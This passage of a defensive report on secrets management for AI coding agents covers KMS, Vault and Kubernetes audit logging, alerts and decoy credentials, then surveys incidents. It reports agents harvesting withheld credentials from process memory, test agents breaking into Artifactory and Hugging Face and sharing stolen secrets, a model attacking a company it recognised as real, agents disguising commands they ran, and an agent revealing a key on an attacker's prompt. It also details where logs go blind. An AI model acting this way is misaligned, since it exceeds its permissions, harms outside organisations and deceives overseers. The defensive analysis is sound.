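Removing the agent's permission also works better than removing a recipient who has a private key, because the agent can no longer use the KMS to decrypt data keys from old or new commits. It can read only the versions whose data keys it has already obtained.

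### Tying a call to a file

By default, a log entry identifies the KMS key but not the file, so if one key protects 40 files, the team can't easily tell which one the agent opened. The `encryptionContext` in the sample entry solves this with a set of labels that KMS binds to the encrypted data key. Decryption works only if the caller supplies the same labels. AWS's *Encryption context* suggests using part of the file's path. The labels appear in the log in clear text, so they mustn't contain secrets.

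In SOPS, a team can set the context in `.sops.yaml`:

```
creation_rules:
  - path_regex: payments/db-creds\.yaml$
    encrypted_regex: ^(data|stringData)$
    key_groups:
      - kms:
          - arn: arn:aws:kms:us-west-2:111122223333:key/1234abcd...
            context:
              File: payments/db-creds
```

Every file that matches a rule gets the same context, so a team needs one rule per file to identify each file in the log. A team with hundreds of files could instead use one context per service and accept a less precise log.

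SOPS stores the whole context in the encrypted file and supplies it automatically when decrypting. AWS recommends storing only part of a path and working out the rest from the file's location, so that decryption fails if someone moves the file. With SOPS, however, if someone copies the "payments" file into the `test` folder, it will still decrypt. The log will still show `payments/db-creds`, which is convenient for an audit because it identifies the original file.

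A key policy can also use the context to restrict access. For example, it can allow `payments-agent` to decrypt only when the context is `File: test/db-creds`. The agent can then work on the test password, but any attempt to open the production file will fail. A reviewer should check a change to a file's context as carefully as a change of recipients.

The SOPS configuration has a context field only for AWS keys. With another cloud provider, a team can get a similar result by using a separate KMS key for each service.

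### When the KMS log is empty

A log can be empty even though someone decrypted a secret, because providers differ in what they record by default. AWS CloudTrail records all KMS operations by default, including decryptions. Google Cloud's *Cloud Key Management Service audit logging* classifies decryption as reading data, so it appears only in the Data Access logs. These logs are off by default for every service except BigQuery because they can become very large, according to Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs overview*. A team that uses SOPS with Google's KMS therefore has no record of its decryptions until an administrator turns the logs on.

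Google Cloud always logs changes to permissions, so the team can find out who gave an agent permission to decrypt. By default, the team can't find out whether the agent used that permission.

Even after an administrator enables the Data Access logs, the basic role for viewing logs doesn't give access to them in their default location. An investigator needs the Private Logs Viewer role to see them, and without it might conclude that no calls took place.

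On AWS, an administrator can exclude KMS events from a CloudTrail trail to reduce its size. The setting applies to all KMS events, and nobody can recover the missing events later. AWS warns that this can hide the use of keys and advises caution about who may change the setting. An agent doesn't need that permission to edit a repository. CloudTrail logs the change itself as a `PutEventSelectors` event, so an alert on that event addresses most of this risk.

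Companies with several AWS accounts should collect logs from all of them. When an identity in one account uses a KMS key in another, both accounts get a log entry, but if KMS rejects the request, only the caller's account gets one. Without the caller's logs, the team that owns the key could miss repeated failed attempts to use it by an agent in a development account.

With SOPS, the most likely gap in the KMS log comes from files that also list an age or PGP key. SOPS tries offline keys before it contacts a KMS, so if Alice has one of those keys on her laptop, she can decrypt the file there without a KMS call or log entry. SOPS's original developers encrypted each file for the KMS and for one PGP key, whose private half they stored securely for emergencies. This is sensible for logging too, because all everyday decryption goes through the KMS. Key groups can go further by making a KMS key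 necessary, so a stolen age key is not enough and obtaining the data key always requires a KMS call.

### Whose name appears in a store's log

Vault's logging is stricter than a KMS's in one respect. A new Vault server has no audit device (a destination for the log), but once an administrator enables one, Vault refuses any request that it can't record in at least one enabled device, according to HashiCorp. A full disk can therefore make Vault unavailable, so the company recommends enabling at least two devices and analysing their logs together.

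HashiCorp's *Audit Log Notes* shows a log entry with the caller's display name, username and policies. The log also contains the full request, with most strings replaced by keyed fingerprints. If an agent reads `payments/db-app` with its own Vault identity, the team can see who read which store entry and when. This is more precise than a KMS log because the Vault request includes the name of the store entry.

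If an administrator disables an audit device, Vault can no longer calculate fingerprints that match the device's old log entries, even if someone re-enables the device at the same path. A team that wants to be able to search the log for a leaked password should therefore avoid recreating its audit devices.

Writes are recorded in the same way, but they need more attention because the new value can reach production without a pull request. Alerting on every write to a production secret, except those by the job that normally rotates it, should produce few false alarms.

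References make attribution harder, because External Secrets Operator reads the store with the identity set in the SecretStore. Suppose an agent proposes changing the "payments" reference from `payments/db-app` to `payments/db-admin`, and Alice approves it without noticing. If all the logs are on, they might contain:

| Time | Log | Identity | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13:40 | Git host | the agent | opens the pull request |
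| 13:55 | Git host | Alice | approves and merges it |
| 13:58 | Kubernetes | Flux's service account | updates the ExternalSecret |
| 13:58 | Vault | `payments-app` | reads `payments/db-admin` |
| 13:58 | Kubernetes | the operator's service account | updates the Secret `db-creds` |

Only the first entry identifies the agent. An investigator who starts with the Vault log has to search the Git history for the commit that introduced `payments/db-admin`. This is quick if the investigator knows to look there, but if the agent committed under a developer's name, the commit will show the developer's name instead of the agent's.

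The first read of `payments/db-admin` is the one to look for, because with an hourly refresh the operator will then read it 24 times a day, and these reads soon look routine. An alert when an identity reads an entry for the first time would catch the change within minutes. It would also go off for every legitimate new reference, so it should include a link to the commit.

The `sops publish` command carries a similar risk. It can copy a file's decrypted contents to Vault, and `.sops.yaml` sets the destination, including the server's address. If an agent changes that address, the next person to publish could send the passwords to the wrong server. SOPS shows the full address and asks for confirmation first, but requiring the security team's approval for changes to `.sops.yaml` is safer than relying on someone to read the prompt.

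### Why reading Kubernetes Secrets bypasses the encryption

Sealed Secrets, SOPS with Flux, and External Secrets Operator all create an ordinary Kubernetes Secret. An agent with permission to read Secrets in `payments` can get the database password there without decrypting the file in Git.

According to Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices*, permission to list or watch Secrets reveals their contents, just like permission to get one. An agent allowed only to list Secrets for troubleshooting can therefore read every Secret in the namespace. Wildcard permissions also include Secrets. The built-in `view` role excludes Secrets, so it is a better choice for an agent that helps with diagnosis.

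If the permission covers the whole cluster, the agent may also be able to read the encryption keys. The Sealed Secrets controller keeps its private keys in Secrets, and Flux usually reads its age or PGP key from one. Someone who reads these keys can also decrypt the old commits, even after losing access to the cluster. A team should therefore treat permission to read Secrets in the controllers' namespaces as equivalent to having the private keys.

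Permission to create Pods gives the same access indirectly and also lets an agent run programs under any service account in the namespace. The Kubernetes documentation advises administrators to treat boundaries within a namespace as weak. An agent that needs to run test programs should run them in a namespace without production credentials.

Kubernetes can log requests for Secrets, but its API server records nothing until an administrator supplies an audit policy. Kubernetes offers several levels of detail. At the `Metadata` level, an entry contains the user, the time, the object and the action, without the contents. This rule applies that level to Secrets:

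```
apiVersion: audit.k8s.io/v1
kind: Policy
rules:
  - level: Metadata
    resources:
      - group: ""
        resources: ["secrets"]
```

The most detailed level, `RequestResponse`, would be a mistake here because it would copy the passwords into the log. The first rule that matches a request sets the level, as Google Cloud's *Audit policy* explains, so the rule for Secrets should come before any general rule.

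Even a good audit policy does not record when a program reads a mounted Secret. Kubernetes fetches the value when a Pod mounts the Secret, and the program then reads it from an ordinary file. The log records who created the Pod, but with GitOps that is usually a Kubernetes or Flux account, so the investigator again has to go back to the commit.

Some other permissions make the log less reliable, and agents shouldn't have them. Anyone who can create tokens for service accounts can act as those accounts, so the log would show the wrong identity. According to the Kubernetes documentation, anyone with access to the `nodes/proxy` resource can run commands in Pods and bypass audit logging.

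### One unexpected call among 400

How much the logs help depends mostly on whether the agent has its own identity. Suppose a team has 40 encrypted files, each with its own data key, and deploys 10 times a day. Each deployment decrypts every file once through the KMS, which makes

40 × 10 = 400 expected calls a day.

One day, a planted instruction leads the agent to decrypt the "payments" file, which it has no reason to open. If the agent has its own identity, the log shows 400 calls by the controller and one by `payments-agent`. The agent is expected to make no calls, so an alert on any call by that identity will catch this one.

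If the agent uses the controller's identity, the log shows 401 calls by the controller. Nobody would notice the extra call, because the number of deployments varies from day to day. If deployments occur independently at an average of 10 a day, the standard deviation is √10, or about 3.2 deployments (126 calls). Even if the agent opened all 40 files, the total would look like a day with 11 deployments.

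The problem is worse with a controller that decrypts the files every time it compares them with the cluster. If it compares them every five minutes, 40 files would produce 40 × 288 = 11,520 calls a day.

An encryption context helps even with a shared identity. If each file has its own context, the team can expect 10 calls per file and will find 11 for "payments". The team has to compare the log with its deployment records to notice the extra call, and retrying a failed deployment could also explain it. The source address may help too, if the agent runs outside the cluster. Both methods take more work and are less reliable than giving the agent its own identity.

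Some agents have a legitimate reason to decrypt. If an agent maintains two test files, the team can list their contexts and set an alert for decryption with any other context. The alert won't detect misuse of the two permitted files, so they shouldn't contain anything valuable.

Giving the agent a separate identity doesn't help if it can still find someone else's credentials. SOPS automatically uses the AWS credentials in the user's home directory, so an agent that runs under Alice's account may make its calls as Alice. The team should start the agent in an environment that contains only its own credentials. Another reason to use a service account for the agent is that when Google Cloud denies a request to read data, it may remove a person's e-mail address from the log entry, but it keeps a service account's.

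According to the Kubernetes documentation, a new user with the same name as a deleted one inherits any permissions that administrators left in place. A team that often creates and deletes agent identities should delete each identity's permissions along with it and not reuse the names.

### Alerts and decoy credentials

Once agents have their own identities, a few alerts cover most of the cases in the table. *KMS audit logging*, from the cloud provider Thalassa Cloud, recommends watching for unusual numbers of decryptions and for callers outside the expected service accounts, and reviewing any key export immediately. Permission changes are also worth an alert, because someone with access to the AWS console could grant themselves use of a KMS key. CloudTrail records such a change as an event like `PutKeyPolicy`.

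Decrypting an old commit with a copied private key leaves no log entry, so log alerts can't detect it, but a decoy credential sometimes can. The team adds a working but powerless credential to an encrypted file, such as an AWS key with no permissions, and makes sure no program uses it. If anyone tries the key, the attempt appears in the AWS log, and the team learns that someone has read the file.

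A decoy credential detects a thief only when the thief tries to use it, not when they read it. If a thief tries five credentials at random from a set of 40 real ones and one decoy, the chance of hitting the decoy is 5 ÷ 41, or about 12%. With five decoys instead of one, the chance of hitting at least one rises to about 46%. A thief who wants only the "payments" password won't try any of the decoys.

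Decoys can also cause false alarms, because an agent asked to test every credential in a repository will try the decoy too. The team should keep a list of decoys outside the repository so that whoever receives the alert can recognise one. Decoys take little effort to set up and are worth adding for files that people can decrypt offline. For files protected only by a KMS, a separate identity and a simple alert will usually detect more than decoys.

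### Working out what to replace

An alert arrives after the agent has received the data key or the password, so the team still has to replace whatever the agent could have read. Good logs can greatly reduce the number of credentials to replace by showing which files the agent opened. For example, if each of the 40 files contains three credentials, there are 120 in total. If the KMS log shows that the agent opened only the "payments" file, the team can rotate that file's data key and replace three credentials. At five minutes per credential, the replacements take 15 minutes.

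If the agent instead had an age key for all 40 files, no log can show that it didn't read them. The team has to replace all 120 credentials, which takes 10 hours at the same rate. It also has to replace any credentials in old commits that are still valid. The same applies to a leaked sealing key, and WrongSecrets notes that the affected values may be spread across dozens of repositories.

If the agent and the controller share a KMS identity, the team can't tell from the log which calls were the agent's. It therefore has to replace every secret that identity could decrypt, even if the agent opened only one file.

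## How AI agents have handled credentials in practice

A team deciding which credentials to withhold from its agents would like to know how likely the agents are to leak or misuse them. Counts of secrets in public commits give a rough estimate of the risk of leaks. Misuse is harder to measure, and most of the evidence comes from AI companies' reports on their own models.

### Secrets in commits made with AI

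GitGuardian, which sells software that finds secrets in code, scans public commits on GitHub. Its report *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counts 28.65 million new plaintext secrets in 2025, 34% more than in 2024. It reports a leak rate of 3.2% for commits that list Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, as a co-author, compared with 1.5% for all public commits.

The monthly figures are more useful, because the gap had closed by the end of the year. The Claude Code rate peaked in August at 31 secrets per 1,000 commits, about 2.4 times the human rate, and fell to 13 by December, about the same as the human rate. GitGuardian links the fall to the release of a new model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, in late September, but says developers' workflows may also have improved.

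The yearly and monthly figures don't fit together. Dividing 28.65 million secrets by 1.94 billion commits gives 14.8 per 1,000, so the "1.5%" seems to be the number of secrets per commit and not the share of commits that contain one. Claude Code's 0.4% share of commits is about 7.76 million, of which 2.16 million date from December. Even if every other month had been as bad as August, the yearly average would have been

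(2.16 × 13 + 5.6 × 31) ÷ 7.76 ≈ 26 per 1,000,

or 2.6%, not 3.2%. GitGuardian's methodology doesn't account for the difference. Claude Code commits probably did leak more often for part of 2025, but the exact ratio is doubtful.

Commit size could explain much of the gap. From April on, Claude Code commits had about twice as many lines as human ones, so if leaks rise in proportion to lines, size alone would double the rate. The comparison also doesn't control for differences between developers or projects. For example, a beginner connecting a new app to five AI services has more keys to leak than a maintainer fixing a typo.

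GitGuardian identifies AI assistance from traces in the commits, as Barrak and colleagues did, so the commits it classes as human may include some agents' work. A person also made each co-authored commit, and we can't tell from the data whether the person or the agent put the secret there.

Kenney and colleagues call the previous edition's figures a vendor measurement and not a census, because they depend on what the detectors cover and how GitGuardian removes duplicates. The detectors also look for readable secrets, so GitGuardian will not count a leak if an agent correctly seals the wrong password for "payments".

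Secrets can leak without being committed. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) examines skills, which are packages of instructions and code that extend an agent. A skill can contain a credential in its written instructions or print one to the screen, which puts it in the model's context. Existing detectors don't cover these channels. An agent might therefore print the "payments" password while debugging and still commit a file that exposes no secrets. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026), a review of the research, adds that scanners can't check temporary output that isn't saved. It also finds that prompting alone doesn't reliably change what models generate, so a written rule against printing secrets is weak protection.

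Agents can also find many secrets on the machines where they run. GitGuardian analysed data that malware called Shai-Hulud 2 stole from 6,943 machines, 59% of them build servers. It found 33,185 different secrets, at least 3,760 of them still valid, and each valid secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine. A developer who removes a key from one settings file before starting an agent may therefore leave about seven other copies on the machine.

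### What system cards report

The *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, Anthropic's account of its tests of the model, reports that earlier versions searched for credentials through `/proc`, the part of Linux that exposes information about running programs. In several cases, they inspected the memory of other programs and obtained credentials that Anthropic had deliberately withheld, including ones for messaging services, source control and Anthropic's own API. Anthropic limited the model to a defensive security programme with selected partners instead of releasing it generally.

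The card gives no rate for these searches. It reports clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million Claude Code transcripts, but that figure covers hiding actions, not taking credentials. The searches matter for credential brokers because a broker holds the key in another program's memory, which doesn't protect the key if the agent can inspect that program.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that in fewer than 0.01% of the completions Anthropic monitored, the model tried to get around safety filters or network restrictions or, more rarely, gained illegitimate access to a service. This category is much broader than credentials. A completion is a single response, and an agent may need hundreds of them for one task. At 200 completions per task, 0.01% could mean that up to 2% of tasks include such an event, though the true share is probably lower because several events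 may happen in the same task.

*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, by METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, collects 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. Anthropic's system cards supplied 21 of them and an OpenAI blog post supplied three, a difference that may reflect what each company publishes more than how its models behave. METR found no case in which an agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased evidence, and concluded that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 cases.

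### An agent that revealed its key when asked

METR (2026) also disclosed that it had been the victim of a theft. In March 2026, a researcher ran agents on a rented server that contained an API key for METR's account with a model developer. The researcher had built the server's web app with AI. The app was supposed to require a login, but a flaw silently disabled that requirement and left the server open to the internet for several days.

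An attacker found the server and prompted an agent to reveal the key. Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 in model credits, which the developer had given METR for free. METR noticed only when staff realised that the increase in usage didn't come from any evaluation. Staff were used to high usage and spurious errors, and not all users could see rate-limited requests on the usage dashboard. Nobody could set a spending limit on the key.

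This is the clearest case for withholding keys, since the agent couldn't have revealed a key it didn't have. If a broker had held the key, the attacker could still have used the models through the exposed agent, but only until METR shut the server down. Narrow permissions limited the damage, since the researcher had no access to sensitive data. METR found no sign that the attacker had taken anything except the one key.

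### Agents that looked for credentials themselves

In the largest incident, the agents used credentials that nobody had given them. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, was testing whether its models could exploit software flaws. The agents had no direct internet access, but they shared a password for Artifactory, a server from which they could install software. Some of them broke through that server to the internet and then into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report in August 2026 that describes which credentials they used along the way:

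| Date in 2026 | Credential | Where agents got it | What they did with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 13 | a Hugging Face user's token | already public on the internet | searched for a file that their task needed |
| June 26 | an Artifactory administrator token | from the shared password, through a flaw | ran commands on the server |
| July 10 | 14 Hugging Face users' credentials | a public dataset | shared them with other agents |
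| July 11 | production credentials | a Hugging Face server's environment variables | shared them and reached cloud storage |
| July 12 | Kubernetes Secret objects | Hugging Face's production systems | copied them to a public location for other agents |
| July 13 | a key to Hugging Face's source code | Hugging Face's systems | changed a private repository and opened a draft pull request |
| July 19 | Artifactory's signing key | files that earlier agents had left behind | created new administrator tokens |

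On July 13, the agents' draft pull request triggered an automated job that ran their code, although nobody had merged the change. Requiring human approval before a merge could not have prevented this. Cleanup was also incomplete. On July 19, agents based on a different model found and used a signing key that the first group had obtained six days earlier.

Permissions stopped at least one agent from reading Kubernetes Secrets with temporary credentials for a Hugging Face server. Another agent used a service account's token to read a secret for the company's Kubernetes access tool, and that secret gave it read-only administrator access to a cluster. Both credentials belonged to machines, and how far each agent got depended on what its machine was allowed to read.

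OpenAI had several chances to notice earlier. A monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, and responders traced the activity to the test, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On July 5, after Artifactory had failed, responders found an administrator-level break-in. They took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials, and the tests resumed two days later. The agents attacked Hugging Face from July 11 to 13. OpenAI connected that break-in to its agents on July 20, after Hugging Face had announced it, partly because Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials that OpenAI found in the agents' files.

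According to The Decoder's *OpenAI admits its autonomous AI models also compromised credentials on other platforms*, Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions over two and a half days. That is nearly five a minute, a rate people would have had trouble keeping up with.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimate that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages and that 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seemed mainly to want to find out how the test scored them. The investigators also found that in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, an agent had made it look as if it had run a different command. These cases were all small, but they weaken METR's earlier conclusion about routine monitoring. OpenAI says that no tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see, so the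 two reports may be describing different records. Either way, a team investigating a stolen password should rely on the secret store's log before the agent's own transcript.

This incident is weak evidence of how often an agent would misuse a credential during ordinary configuration work. OpenAI had switched off safeguards and was asking the agents to break into software, and no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its production setup and instructions could reduce the models' tendency to attack outside systems to less than 1% of the original level, which is encouraging, though the result is the company's own.

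### Three break-ins that the victims hadn't noticed

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own security tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations. The models were told they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding with a testing partner.

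Credentials played a part each time:

- Claude Opus 4.7 took application and infrastructure credentials from a company whose name matched the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into its systems.
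- An internal test model read credentials from a debugging page that a company had left open. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

The models used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords. Opus 4.7 recognised that it was probably attacking a real company and continued anyway, so the false instructions don't fully explain its behaviour.

The earliest incidents date from April, but Anthropic didn't find them until July 24. The two organisations it managed to contact hadn't noticed anything. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model broke into a real system, or about one in 23,500. This rate doesn't apply to agents that edit repositories, because most of them haven't been told to attack anything.

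### How much people can review

Agents also give reviewers more to check. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) reports on 802 developers whose pull requests rose to 2.09 times their earlier level. If reviewers spent the same total time as before, each pull request would get about 48% as much time. However, the number of pull requests doesn't measure how many errors reviewers miss, and a changed line in a credential file may take much less time to read than a new feature.

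Larger commits add to the review load. GitGuardian's figures on commit size are inconsistent. It reports in one passage that human and AI-assisted commits were about the same size by the end of 2025, and in another that Claude Code commits remain larger. Its recommendation to keep automated scanning in the workflow makes sense in either case.

Reviewing the records after an incident is even harder. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI's offices and had more than 70,000 messages and files to examine. At ten seconds each, reading them would take one person 194 hours, not counting the roughly 1,300 very long transcripts. The investigators left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. METR had a different problem in March, when its staff overlooked real misuse because they were used to false alarms. It has since worked to remove those false alarms.

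None of this measures how well people review configuration changes. A reviewer with twice as many pull requests might skim all of them, or skim only the harmless ones and check every credential carefully.

### A new risk or familiar mistakes

One reading of this record is that agents repeat the mistakes of people and scripts, only faster. Most of the incidents began with something ordinary, such as a public token, a weak password or a server without a working login. *Agent Authenticator* examines five other incidents and identifies four recurring problems:

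- Anything in the agent's environment can read its credentials, and they work from anywhere.
- The safeguards run inside the agent that they are supposed to control.
- The credentials allow much more than the task needs, and for too long.
- The records don't distinguish the agent from its user.

A carelessly written deployment script can have all of these problems except the second, and people building agent tools are evidently keeping old habits. The paper also cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, which are programs that connect agents to outside services. Of these, 53% relied on permanent keys or personal tokens, while only 8.5% used OAuth, a standard way to issue limited tokens.

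The other reading is that agents are a new kind of risk because they look for ways around obstacles. A script whose password fails will stop or try the same password again. The agents in the OpenAI incident searched for other people's credentials, tested them and passed them on to hundreds of other agents. Some versions of Mythos Preview inspected other programs' memory, which a normal deployment script would not do either.

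The first reading explains well why the credentials were available, but the second better explains what the agents did with them. The familiar remedies are probably enough for leaks in commits, since by December 2025 Claude Code leaked secrets at about the same rate as people. But a team should assume that a capable agent that gets stuck on a task may use any credential it can reach. To withhold the "payments" password, the team must therefore keep it off the agent's machine altogether, including out of old files and the memory of other programs. Limits on where an agent can connect also matter, because keeping credentials off the machine wouldn't have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, whose credentials OpenAI had never given to its agents.

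### An experiment with encrypted and referenced secrets

None of these studies and incident reports tests how agents handle Sealed Secrets, SOPS files or references to a secret store. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* notes a lack of benchmarks that measure leaks under realistic development conditions. A useful experiment could work like this:

1. Build several copies of one repository for the "payments" service that differ only in how they handle secrets. One would use ordinary Kubernetes Secrets as a baseline. The others would use Sealed Secrets, SOPS with the agent as a recipient, SOPS with only public keys, references to a store, and passwords that Vault issues.
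2. Give agents routine tasks, such as replacing a password or repairing a failed login. In half of the runs, plant an instruction in a bug report that asks for a credential.
3. Place decoy credentials in the home directory, in an old commit and in another program's environment.
4. Record whether any value appears in a commit, transcript, log or outgoing request, whether the agent tried a decoy, and whether "payments" can log in afterwards.
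5. Ask developers without agents to do some of the same tasks.

The last step would help to decide between the two readings, because current comparisons don't give people and agents the same work.

The experiment would need about 1,530 runs per copy, or roughly 9,200 for six copies, to tell a leak rate of 3% from one of 1.5% with the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Measuring rarer behaviour takes even more runs. If no agent uses a decoy in 3,000 runs, researchers can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below one in 1,000, but only for tasks like the ones they tested.

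Reviewers would then receive a sample of the resulting pull requests, some with planted errors, such as an added recipient, a wider scope, a weak password or a reference to `payments/db-admin`. Researchers would randomly assign each reviewer to see the ordinary diff, a decrypted diff or a protected job's report, and would count missed errors and wrongly rejected changes. About 90 reviews of faulty changes per group would be enough to distinguish a 50% detection rate from a 70% rate. The researchers should also double the workload for half the reviewers.

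Most of the changes would have to be harmless, because reviewers who find an error in every second pull request will probably check more carefully than they do at work. If one change in ten is faulty, each group has to review about 900 pull requests.
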